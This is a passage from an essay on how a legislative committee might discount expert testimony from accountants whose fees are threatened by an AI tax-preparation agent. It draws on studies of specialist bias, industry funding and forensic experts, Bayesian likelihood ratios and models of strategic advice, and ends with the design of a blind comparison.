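If self-interest dominated, the people whose jobs AI threatens most should rate its abilities lowest. The best test of this in a single profession is *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), a survey of 1,736 tax advisers in Germany between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax jobs a computer could already do, and then a random selection of them saw official estimates from a government research institute.

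The institute's estimate for tax advisers was 62%, and 97.7% of the advisers guessed lower. Those who saw all four official figures raised their estimates by an average of 13.1 percentage points for tax clerks but only 9.1 for tax advisers. The smaller increase for their own job could be *motivated skepticism*, examining unwelcome evidence much more harshly than welcome evidence. It could also be sensible, because the advisers know their own job better than an institute does.

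The advisers' answers about clerks are evidence against a simple explanation based on self-interest. Many advisers employ clerks and would profit if software did the clerks' work, yet 99.3% guessed below the official figure for clerks too. Nobody could guess above that figure, because it was 100%, but the advisers also guessed low for certified tax assistants, whose official figure of 80% left room to guess too high. Unfamiliarity may explain much of this, since more than two-thirds of the smallest firms never used generative AI. The official figures are also an imperfect standard, because they count every core task equally and measure what is technically possible.

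Broader surveys mostly point the other way. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Exposure scores rate white-collar jobs as more automatable, so the people at greater risk were more willing to admit it. However, they were answering an anonymous survey, not trying to persuade a legislature.

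In the Boston Fed's survey, workers who strongly denied that AI had made them more productive had an estimated 6.4% chance of fearing for their jobs. The estimate was 6.1% for those who strongly agreed and 21.2% for those who were neutral. If frightened workers coped by dismissing AI, fear should be common among the strongest deniers, but it was rare. However, dismissing AI might be what keeps them calm, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule that out.

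A witness's attitude to her employer may matter as much as her exposure to automation. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) found that job satisfaction and trust strongly predicted what workers thought automation would do to their work, and that how routine their tasks were was not the strongest predictor. A ledger of interests might therefore include how the witness's employer has treated her.

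The evidence is too thin to justify assuming that a threatened professional underrates AI. Most of these surveys measure fear or expectations about jobs, but the committee needs to know about errors in judging what AI can do. A direct test would be to ask accountants, software sellers and people with no stake to predict the agent's score in a blind comparison, and then run the comparison.

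## Estimate how far interest bends expert judgement

Medicine offers the closest substitute for such a test. Some researchers have asked specialists to judge the value of a service they provide and compared their answers with those of people who provide something else. Others have assigned the interest at random, which helps separate its effect from the other reasons experts disagree.

### Prostate cancer

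A man whose prostate cancer has not spread can usually choose between surgery, radiation and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumor and treat it only if it gets worse. Urologists do the surgery and radiation oncologists give the radiation.

*Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (Fowler, Collins and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists in the United States. For men with a mid-grade tumor and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists considered surgery and external radiation equivalent.

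In *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, Kim, Gross and colleagues (2014) varied a hypothetical patient's PSA level (a protein in the blood) and Gleason score (a grade for how abnormal the tumor's cells look). For a PSA of 4 to 10 and a Gleason score of 7, 87.5% of urologists recommended surgery, compared with 20.9% of radiation oncologists. For a much more dangerous cancer, with a PSA above 20 and a Gleason score of 8 to 10, the figures were 35.2% and 0.2%. Urologists recommended surgery more often in both cases, but their support for it was 52 percentage points lower for the more dangerous cancer, so their advice still carried information about the patient.

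Both surveys used imaginary patients. *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of real consultations from 2010 to 2014, in which 108 men at a university hospital each saw a urologist and a radiation oncologist. The two doctors' advice matched for only 33 of the men. Urologists recommended surgery 79% of the time and radiation 31%, while radiation oncologists recommended surgery 57% of the time and radiation 68%. (A doctor could rate several options as equally good.) But advice counted as matching only if it was identical. The urologist recommended only surgery and the radiation oncologist only radiation in just 14 of the 75 mismatches. In another 23, the radiation oncologist rated the two treatments equally.

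These gaps don't show which specialty was wrong. To judge that, we need outside evidence, and Delaney and colleagues cite a 2016 trial that found no difference in ten-year survival between the options. The radiation oncologists who had called the treatments equivalent in 1998 were closer to this result than the urologists, most of whom thought surgery saved more lives. But in the later survey by Kim and colleagues, each specialty rated its own treatment better for survival. Calling the treatments equivalent may also have suited the radiation oncologists. In the hospital where the consultations took place, a urologist did the biopsy and gave the patient his diagnosis, so a radiation oncologist who then persuaded the patient that the treatments were equal could make him more likely to choose radiation.

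The two specialties agreed about active surveillance, which urologists recommended 31% of the time and radiation oncologists 35%. This agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because both specialties lose work when a patient decides to wait, and comparing two groups can't reveal a bias they share.

### Mammography

Conclusions can differ by profession even in systematic reviews, papers that gather the studies on a question using a stated search method. We might expect less bias there than in treatment advice, which depends partly on what a patient values. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) graded 59 conclusions from 50 such reviews, counting a conclusion as favorable if, for example, it said that the benefits of screening outweighed the harms. Clinicians reached favorable conclusions in 12 of 19 cases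 (63%), and other authors, mostly from public health and statistics, in 13 of 40 (32%). For women aged 50 to 69, the figures were 7 of 9 for clinicians and 3 of 11 for the others. These proportions are safer to use than the paper's odds ratios, one of which (0.06) falls outside its own printed confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.56.

The researchers found no strong evidence that differences in the reviews' methods explained the gap. But income from reading mammograms can't explain much of it either, because only four of the clinicians worked in radiology. Money may still have mattered in other ways, since authors who declared a relevant financial interest reached favorable conclusions in 6 of 8 cases, compared with 10 of 32 for authors who declared none. These numbers are small, and some authors appear more than once.

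Raichand and colleagues also cite an analysis of twelve guidelines on screening women in their forties. Five of the eight guidelines that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among their authors, and none of the other four did. The odds of recommending routine screening were 6.05 times as high when a radiologist was an author, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity. The result was not statistically significant, so it adds very little to the larger study.

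### Studies that companies pay for

Research on company funding covers many more cases. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

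Standard checks for bad methods did not explain the difference. The company-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So a committee can't assume that a vendor's test is unbiased just because it is technically careful.

Goldman's figures on cancer drugs look far more dramatic when we count unfavorable studies, which made up 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies and only 5% of company-sponsored ones, a ratio of nearly eight. If we count the studies that were *not* unfavorable, the figures are 62% and 95%, a ratio of about 1.5. Comparing these effects therefore requires checking which outcome the researchers counted.

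Newer research supports this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of trials with mixed funding. Both groups had some industry money, so the gap between them probably understates the effect of having any industry funding.

Some studies find no significant link between funding and conclusions. One is *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covers 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients. However, 32 of the 40 industry trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that had other sponsors (64%). The ratio, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's figures, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect of the usual size.

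### Explanations other than interest

A urologist may recommend surgery for reasons other than protecting her income. She has spent years learning to operate, and may trust surgery because she does it well. She remembers her own patients' recoveries and hears less about men who did well with radiation. She may also have chosen urology because she already believed in surgery, before she had any financial stake in it.

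Clinicians who favor mammography could also be right. They may favor it because they have treated women whose cancers were found late and know something about the disease that a statistician doesn't. Raichand and colleagues attribute their results to both the expertise and the competing interests of the authors they studied.

Better knowledge of the facts doesn't seem to explain everything. Fowler and colleagues found that urologists and radiation oncologists gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications from each treatment but still recommended different treatments. They seem to have disagreed more about how to weigh the risks than about how large the risks were.

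### When researchers assign the interest at random

Researchers can rule out training, choice of career and superior knowledge by randomly assigning opposite interests to similar people. Murrie and colleagues did this with 108 practicing forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). Courts ask such experts how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Records from real cases can't show whether payment biases them, because lawyers look for experts who already favor their side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point about most earlier research on the subject.

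In the experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, researchers trained the experts for two days on two standard scoring tools, then paid each of them $400 to score what looked like real cases. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Each met an actor playing a lawyer for their side, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. All the experts then scored the same four offenders.

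Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias. The effect was larger on the tool that left more room for judgment. The experts had the same training and files, so the side that hired them must have caused the difference. But the experiment can't separate the money from the lawyers' remarks or from a feeling of loyalty, which *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* lists among the likely causes.

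A series of experiments on lawsuits shows that people can become biased even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly made each one the plaintiff or the defendant. The students guessed what a judge had awarded and were rewarded for coming close to the real figure, $30,560. Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. When students were first asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, but this made no difference, and people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves.

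*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a related experiment from 1995 in which some people learned their role before reading the file and others only after reading it and making their guesses. If bias comes from how people read the evidence, it should be stronger in those who knew their role from the start. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found that people who knew their role early were less likely to settle. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their statistical analyses favored no effect. The original results are probably too large to use as a guide to the size of the bias.

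Professionals with real money at stake also show this bias, though sometimes only slightly. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides to list comparable school districts. The average teacher's salary was $27,633 in the districts that union presidents chose and $26,922 in those that board presidents chose, a difference of less than 3%. The answers went only to the researchers, so neither side had an obvious reason to bluff.

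### The radiologists' objection

Many specialists object to this whole line of research. In *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* (2022), Appavoo, a radiologist at the University of Alberta, argues that accusing radiologists of self-interest is an ad hominem attack. When experts signed an open letter against Canada's 2018 breast screening guideline, the chair of the task force that wrote the guideline replied that "they earn a living carrying out imaging services". Appavoo points out that many Canadian specialists have long waiting lists and would gain little from more patients. The government pays for screening and also funds the task force, so it has a financial interest in recommending less screening.

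Appavoo's more serious complaint is that fear of conflicts of interest keeps knowledgeable people off guideline panels. Kidney specialists chaired the panels behind the 2011 and 2018 guidelines, and the 2018 team had no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. That team relied partly on the Canadian National Breast Screening Studies, large trials from the 1980s that found no benefit from mammograms. In the trial of women in their forties, 24 had late-stage cancer, and 19 of those were in the group that received mammograms. Random assignment would produce a split that lopsided about 3 times in 1,000. Witnesses have since said that staff at some sites steered women with symptoms into the mammogram group, which would make screening look useless or even harmful. Appavoo thinks breast cancer specialists would have made the panel face this problem.

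Appavoo is an interested witness too, and uses the same kind of argument when suggesting that the task force casts doubt on screening to save the government money. But people can see that 19 and 5 is a strange result for a random draw without trusting a radiologist. A legislator should discount what an interested expert asks people to take on her word, but her interest is no reason to discount evidence that others can check. If the accountant shows that the vendor's test left out every return with missing records, her fees don't affect whether that is true.

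The objection is also a reason for a committee not to exclude interested experts from its inquiry. Economists with no stake in tax preparation might accept the vendor's test because they don't know that missing records are common. Using interested experts without letting them control the verdict is a matter of panel design.

### A rough range

We can compare these findings by estimating how many more experts in every hundred reach the conclusion that suits them because they have a stake in it. When two groups have opposite interests, the gap between them includes both groups' biases, so we halve it in the table. This assumes that both groups are equally biased, which may be unfair to one of them.

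| Comparison | Group that gains | Other group | Gap in points | Estimated bias of one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, PSA 4 to 10 and Gleason 7 (Kim and colleagues) | 87.5% | 20.9% | 67 | 33 |
| Surgery, real consultations (Delaney and colleagues) | 79% | 57% | 22 | 11 |
| Radiation, real consultations (Delaney and colleagues) | 68% | 31% | 37 | 18 |
| Mammography reviews (Raichand and colleagues) | 63% | 32% | 31 | 31 |
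| Company-sponsored studies (Cochrane), if half of other studies are favorable | 67% | 50% | 17 | 17 |
| Forensic experts (Murrie and colleagues), largest effect, if neutral experts would split evenly | 66.5% | 33.5% | 33 | 16 |

These estimates suggest a bias of roughly 10 to 30 percentage points when experts without the stake would be about evenly divided, and 15 is a reasonable starting guess. If 50 of every 100 accountants with nothing to lose would tell the committee that the AI agent is unfit for the work, then by this estimate 60 to 80 of every 100 who fear losing clients would say so. The bias should be smaller when the evidence is overwhelming, because few experts are left to sway.

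Interest may account for only part of this range, since in most rows training and choice of career could also contribute. An accountant who would call the agent unfit whatever the facts gives the committee no information, whether the cause is her income or her education. But an expert who disagrees with outsiders because she knows more deserves a smaller discount.

### Why the range may not carry over to AI

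An accountant who believes AI will end her career has more at stake than a urologist who loses one patient to radiation treatment and will have another next week. She may therefore be more biased, but none of these studies measured how bias grows with the size of the stake. The forensic experts leaned toward their side for $400 and a hint of future work, so a small stake may cause much of the bias.

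The bias probably also depends on how subjective the claim is. The forensic experts were more biased on the more subjective tool, and the Pennsylvania negotiators, whose task involved salary figures that anybody could look up, differed by less than 3%. By analogy, we should expect relatively little bias, near the low end of the range, in an accountant's estimate of the agent's arithmetic errors, and much more, near the high end, in her opinion of whether it has good judgment.

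Witnesses at a hearing could be biased by more than the range because of how they are chosen. The surveys covered ordinary specialists, most of whom had no audience to persuade, and the forensic experiment prevented lawyers from choosing their experts. But a society of accountants picks its own spokesperson, and is unlikely to send a member who thinks the agent does good work.

AI also changes faster than surgery does. A urologist and a radiation oncologist compare treatments that have existed for decades, but an accountant may be judging an agent she last tried two versions ago. She could greatly underestimate what it can do even if she had no stake in the answer. The German tax advisers' low estimates for their clerks' jobs fit this explanation. A range drawn from medicine and the courts covers only the error that comes from taking a side, so a committee would have to allow separately for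 out-of-date knowledge.

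## Calculate the discount

A legislator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to turn an estimate of an expert's bias into a discount. She states her starting belief as odds, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the testimony.

Suppose the legislator starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the AI agent can prepare a partnership return as well as a licensed accountant. Suppose also that an honest accountant would tell the committee "it can't" 90% of the time when the agent can't do the work and, by mistake, 20% of the time when it can. The accountant's denial is then 4.5 times as likely if the agent can't do the work as if it can (0.90 / 0.20). The odds become 4.5 to 1 against the agent, and the legislator's belief that it can do the work falls from 50% to 18%.

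Now suppose there is an even chance that the accountant would deny it because of her fees, whatever she had seen. If the agent can't do the work, the chance of a denial is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.95. If it can, the chance is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.60. The discount is the drop in the ratio from 4.5 to about 1.58, and the legislator's belief now falls only to 39%.

Evidence from medicine and the courts suggests a bias of 10 to 30 percentage points. If accountants without a stake would be evenly divided, that means 20% to 60% of accountants with a stake deny automatically, so a 50% chance of automatic denial is toward the high end. The starting guess of 15 points corresponds to 30%.

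| Chance that she would deny regardless | Ratio of her denial | Belief that the agent can do the work, after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 18% |
| 20% | 2.56 | 28% |
| 30% | 2.11 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.58 | 39% |
| 60% | 1.41 | 41% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 48% |

A little bias makes a denial much weaker evidence. When 20% of accountants automatically deny that the agent can do the work, the chance of a denial if it can't barely changes, from 90% to 92%. But the chance of a denial if it can do the work rises from 20% to 36%, and a denial was only persuasive because honest accountants seldom make one about software that works.

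However biased she is, the ratio for her denial never drops below 1 in this calculation, so her denial is never evidence that the agent works. People sometimes infer that the agent must be good because accountants are fighting it, but that would follow only if accountants denied more often when the agent worked than when it didn't. They might spend more on lobbying when it works, but it is odd to assume that they would also be more likely to deny that it does.

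The discount also matters less when the witness knows little. Suppose an honest accountant would say "agents won't manage this within three years" 60% of the time if they won't and 50% of the time if they will. Her ratio is 1.2 before any discount, and about 1.07 if there is an even chance that she would say this regardless of the truth. The committee loses almost nothing by ignoring her on that question, whether or not she is biased.

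### Admissions against interest

An *admission against interest* is a statement that harms the speaker's own stake, such as an accountant telling the committee that the agent prepares partnership returns well. The honest accountant says this 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so the statement is 8 times as likely when it is true. If an accountant whose job is at stake has a 50% chance of denying it regardless of the truth, those figures fall to 40% and 5%, but the ratio is still 8. The legislator will hear half as many admissions, but each one should raise her belief from 50% to 89%, just as it would if the witness had nothing to lose.

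An admission should also change how much weight the rest of the speech gets. An accountant who concedes that the agent handles payroll filings well evidently doesn't deny everything. If she then says it fails at partnership returns, that denial should get a ratio closer to 4.5 than to 1.58. A flat denial instead raises the chance that she is an automatic denier from 50% to about 65%. A well-coached witness may concede something that earns her little, so the staff should check the interest ledger to see how much income the concession puts at risk. If payroll filings bring in 2% of her fees, admitting that the agent does them well proves little.

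Admissions are valuable because they are rare, so a few false ones can greatly weaken them as evidence, which is another reason the ledger matters. Suppose one accountant in ten has an undeclared reason to praise the agent, such as a business selling courses on it, and would praise it regardless. Half still deny that it can do the work regardless, and the remaining four in ten are honest. The chance of an "admission" is now 42% if the agent can do the work and 14% if it can't, so the ratio falls from 8 to 3.

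Out-of-date knowledge is less of a problem when an expert admits that AI can do a task than when they deny it. An accountant who found in 2024 that an agent handled depreciation correctly is probably still right, since newer versions are usually better, but one who found that it couldn't may well be wrong by now.

### A witness who demands stronger evidence

Few professionals deny everything automatically. A motivated skeptic responds to evidence but asks for more of it before she concedes.

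Suppose each accountant's experience with the agent can be summarized as a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve centered on 1 if the agent can do the work and on 0 if it can't, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. A fair-minded accountant says "it can" when her number is above 0.5, the halfway point. She will say this 69% of the time if the agent can do the work and 31% if it can't. Her admission therefore has a ratio of 2.24, and so does her denial.

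An accountant with more to lose doesn't admit that the agent can do the work until her number passes 1.5. If the agent can do the work, she admits it only 31% of the time, and if it can't, she still says it can 7% of the time, so the ratio for an admission rises to 4.62. Her denials become much more common (69% if the agent can do the work, 93% if it can't), and their ratio drops to 1.35. If a legislator starts from even odds, her denial lowers the legislator's belief that the agent can do the work to 43%, compared with 31% for the fair-minded accountant's denial. Her admission raises it to 82%, compared with 69%.

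The automatic denier's admission is worth as much as a neutral expert's, but the demanding witness's is worth more, because she needed better evidence before she would make it. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues similarly that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harms in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. The staff don't have to decide which kind of witness they are facing, because in both models only the denial needs a discount.

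### Ten denials can be worth less than one

Ten accountants now testify, and all of them say the agent can't do the work. If each one independently has an even chance of denying it automatically, the legislator can raise 1.58 to the tenth power. The odds come to about 99 to 1, so she can be nearly certain that the agent can't do it.

But the same bill threatens all ten accountants. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the whole profession denies the agent can do the work, whatever the truth, and an even chance that all ten speak honestly. Ten honest accountants would all deny it about 35% of the time if the agent can't do the work (0.9 to the tenth power) and almost never if it can. Ten denials are therefore about 1.35 times as likely if the agent can't do the work as if it can (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, divided by 0.5). Her belief that the agent can do the work falls only to 43%.

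A single denial had a ratio of 1.58, so adding the other nine witnesses weakened the case. Under these assumptions, the ratio peaks at 1.74 with two denials, then falls to 1.59 with five and 1.12 with twenty. Honest experts make mistakes, so a large group of them should include someone who disagrees. When nobody does, the more likely explanation is that they have united to protect their shared interests.

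*Too good to be true* (2016) reports the same effect in police line-ups. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased toward the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. If one in a hundred is biased and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability to 95%. The paper applies the same model to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, and finds that rejecting unanimous guilty verdicts would have substantially reduced false convictions.

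A dissenter can therefore strengthen the majority's case. If two accountants deny and a third admits, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 against the agent, compared with 1.7 to 1 when all three deny, because the admission shows that the profession isn't united in protecting its jobs. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. With nine denials and one admission, the model gives a ratio above 90,000 to 1, which is not credible. The model treats honest accountants' judgments as fully independent, but real accountants read the same trade press and may all have tried the same old version of the agent.

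Selecting the witness can make testimony weak evidence even if nobody is biased. Suppose the society has ten honest members to choose from, each with her own opinion, and sends one who thinks the agent is unfit. If the agent can do the work, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of the ten thinks it can't, so the witness's sincere denial has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.12.

### When attacking a motive is a fallacy

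"She would say that, she's an accountant" is an ad hominem argument: it targets the speaker instead of what she said. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* lists three variants, which insult the person, point out an inconsistency in her words or deeds, or cast suspicion on her motives. This example is the last kind, called circumstantial. Critical thinking textbooks traditionally treat all three as fallacies, but *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* notes that even within this tradition they are increasingly accepted as reasonable in some cases.

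The likelihood ratio calculated above measures only how strongly the accountant's word supports a claim, so the discount applies only when the legislators have to rely on her word. If she says she has never seen software catch an undeclared loan between partners, "she's protecting her fees" is a relevant reply. The same reply is a fallacy if she shows them a return on which the agent deducted the same van twice, because they can see the two deductions for themselves, however likely she was to report them truthfully.

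Her interest still affects which return she brought. The double deduction is real, but it may be the only one in four hundred returns, and her claim that it is typical again rests on her word. The legislators can accept the error as proved and still discount the suggestion that it is common.

Researchers disagree about how people treat such attacks. The pragma-dialectics school holds that people judge arguments partly by rules of fair discussion, so an argument that breaks a rule should not change anyone's belief. Garssen, in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, reports that people consistently judged clear violations unreasonable. But people can call a remark unfair and still be swayed by it. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of the experiment that measured changes in belief. They found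 that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant evidence, which the rule-based theory can't explain. They also think it very unlikely that jurors can suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to.

People can recognize which criticisms are relevant to a claim and still discount the claim by the wrong amount. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 439 American college students read short scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students also read that the study behind the claim had no control group, and others that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for over eight years. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale. Across all topics, a flaw in the research lowered the average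 rating by 0.63 and a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reputation for sloppy work lowered it by only 0.15.

The researchers had expected the conflict of interest to do less damage than the flaw. That seems right, because a cancer study with no control group supports almost nothing, while a consultant's properly run study still supports something. Either the students discounted the consultant too much or they gave too little weight to the missing control group. They knew nothing else about the scientists, so a committee with weeks to investigate might do better. Still, a vendor could hope to do as much damage with much less work by mentioning the accountant's fees instead of looking for a flaw in her evidence.

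### What economic models add

So far we have assumed that the accountant's bias is constant, but a biased adviser may choose her words knowing that the listener will discount them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this situation for a well-informed adviser whose statements the listener can't check. It finds that the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

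For example, suppose the committee must decide what share of small-business returns can skip an accountant's review. The accountant knows what share the agent handles safely, while the committee considers every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. The committee wants to exempt exactly the safe share, and she wants it to exempt 10 percentage points less. If the committee believed her exact figure, she would understate the share by 10 points, and if it added 10 points to correct for that, she would understate it by 20. The committee therefore can't use an exact figure from her, but it can believe her when she says whether the safe share is above or below 70%. If she says "below", the committee exempts 35%, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", it exempts 85%. When the true share is exactly 70%, she wants 60%, which is 25 points from either result. She prefers 35% when the true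 share is lower and 85% when it is higher, so she gains nothing by lying.

If the witness wanted 25 points less than the committee, no dividing line would work, and the committee would learn nothing from what she said. When a committee can't check an interested witness's claims, it should therefore ask coarse questions about them and be suspicious of precise figures.

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker should sometimes prefer advisers who share her own bias. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) works through a simple version of this argument. Suppose a legislator favors a bill because it is worth 4 points to her voters. The bill also has a general effect on everyone, equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, which only her adviser, an accountant, knows. The accountant would lose 5 points from the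 bill, so she calls it a good idea only if the general effect is above 5. When she calls it bad, the effect could be anything from −10 to 5, with an average of −2.5. Adding the 4 points for her voters, the legislator still expects a net gain of 1.5 points, so she ignores the advice and votes yes.

An adviser who also gains 4 points calls the bill bad only if the general effect is below −4. The general effect then averages −7, so the legislator changes her vote. She can expect 4.9 points with this adviser, 4.5 with a neutral one, and 4 with the accountant, which is no better than having no advice. A legislator leaning against the bill could change her vote if the accountant called it good, but not if a salesman did.

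An admission has a high ratio whoever hears it, but it is useful for making a decision only if the listener was about to do the opposite. Letterie and Swank show that if the legislator must persuade colleagues who lean the other way, she may do better with an adviser closer to their views. She learns less from that adviser herself, but the adviser's approval will convince her colleagues.

### When a second witness helps

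The usual remedy for a biased witness is to add an opposing one, but the models support this only under certain conditions. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let a decision maker consult two fully informed experts in turn. Hearing the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but hearing both always helps if their biases are opposed, and allowing rebuttals can then bring out the whole truth. The second expert in this model has no knowledge to add, whereas a second accountant might add some if she handles farms and the first handles restaurants. But on a question that both accountants can answer equally well, the committee is better off hearing one accountant and one vendor than two accountants.

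The committee's job is easier when it can check the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied witnesses who can hide facts but can't fake them. Suppose the vendor has tested its agent on five kinds of return and shows the committee three results. A skeptical committee assumes that the other two are terrible. If one of them is only mediocre, the vendor does better by showing it, so only the worst result is worth hiding. A committee that reasons this way may not need an opposing witness.

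This works only if the committee knows that there were five tests. Otherwise, it won't notice that two are missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among witnesses is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, though it can be if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one witness wants it known. The accountant wants the committee to know about a bad result on partnership returns, and the vendor wants it to know about a good one, but it may be that neither wants to reveal that accountants and agents both do badly.

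The cost of disclosing evidence can undo the benefit of hearing a second witness. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models witnesses who each hold different evidence and can reveal or hide it. Suppose the society would have to spend $50,000 to remove clients' names from its files before the committee could read them. If it were the only witness, it might pay, because silence would make the committee suspicious. If the vendor will testify too, the society can expect the vendor's evidence to correct some of that suspicion, so it has less reason to pay. The same can happen with the vendor. The committee then has two witnesses but learns less from each, and it can end up worse off than with one, even though the two have opposite interests.

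The result reverses when witnesses lose more by hiding evidence than by revealing it, for example because an auditor might find it and impose a fine. Each additional witness then makes the others more forthcoming. A committee planning to hear both sides should therefore make evidence less burdensome to disclose, or penalize hiding it, before inviting witnesses.

A better-informed witness may also be more biased. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) examines this trade-off. A leader can consult an adviser who shares her politics, one who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first do best to drop the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. She should replace the better-informed adviser only if the bias grows further.

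### Which investors discount correctly

All these models assume that listeners know about the bias and allow for it. This assumption can be tested in the stock market, where brokerage firms publish their analysts' opinions and exchanges record how investors then trade. Analysts have reasons to be positive, because a "buy" recommendation brings in more trading business than a "sell", and companies freeze out analysts who criticize them. The pressure is stronger on "affiliated" analysts, whose firm also helps the company they rate issue its shares.

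Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared analysts' stock recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They used trade size to separate institutions, such as pension funds, from individuals. Only 4.5% of recommendations were negative, so to interpret them correctly, an investor had to treat each one as less favorable than it sounded.

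Institutions discounted the analysts' recommendations. They sold after a "hold", showed no unusual reaction to a "buy", and bought only after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst. Individuals took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing unusual after a "hold", whether or not the analyst was affiliated. A portfolio that followed the recommendations literally lost money, and lost more when the analysts were affiliated.

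The difficulty of learning which analysts were affiliated might explain why individual investors didn't discount those analysts more, but not why they failed to discount analysts in general. They also showed no unusual reaction to recommendations from analysts at firms that never help companies issue shares, even though those analysts were the least biased and their independence was easy to see. Affiliated analysts' recommendations were more inflated for stocks that many analysts covered, so more competition didn't help.

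Analysts may choose to cover companies they already like, so some of their optimism could be sincere. Malmendier and Shanthikumar later tried to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion by comparing recommendations with the same analysts' earnings forecasts, which are aimed at a more sophisticated audience. But the cause doesn't matter to an investor deciding how far to trust a "buy", because the ratio depends only on how often analysts would say "buy" about a bad stock.

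That frequency limits the ratio. Suppose half of all stocks were poor investments and every negative recommendation was for one of them. A poor stock would still have no negative recommendation 91% of the time, so the absence of one would have a ratio of at most 1.1. The committee's staff can do the same calculation with the accountants' society's old press releases. If the society has commented on forty new software products, said "this can't replace our members' work" about thirty-eight of them, and been wrong about roughly half of the forty, its next denial has a ratio of at most about 1.1.

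## Test whether doubt comes from interest or from knowledge

Suppose the AI agent prepares a business owner's return, and the accountant rates it 4 out of 10 while the owner rates it 8. The accountant may have marked it down because the agent threatens her fees, or because she noticed a missing form that will cost the owner money in three years. The committee should discount her 4 if her fees explain the gap, but trust it and ignore the owner's 8 if her training does. If the committee guesses wrong, its correction will make its estimate worse.

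An accountant can spot a missing form on any tax return, but she has a financial reason to mark down only the returns she thinks a machine prepared. Researchers can therefore test whether doubt comes from knowledge or interest with a blind comparison, in which the judges aren't told whether a person or a machine did the work.

### How to run a blind comparison

For the tax bill, the state's tax agency would draw a hundred sets of client papers at random, without excluding messy ones. A licensed accountant and the agent would each prepare a return from the same papers and instructions. If the accountant may phone the client, the agent must be able to send the client questions too. Otherwise the test would partly measure who had access to the client.

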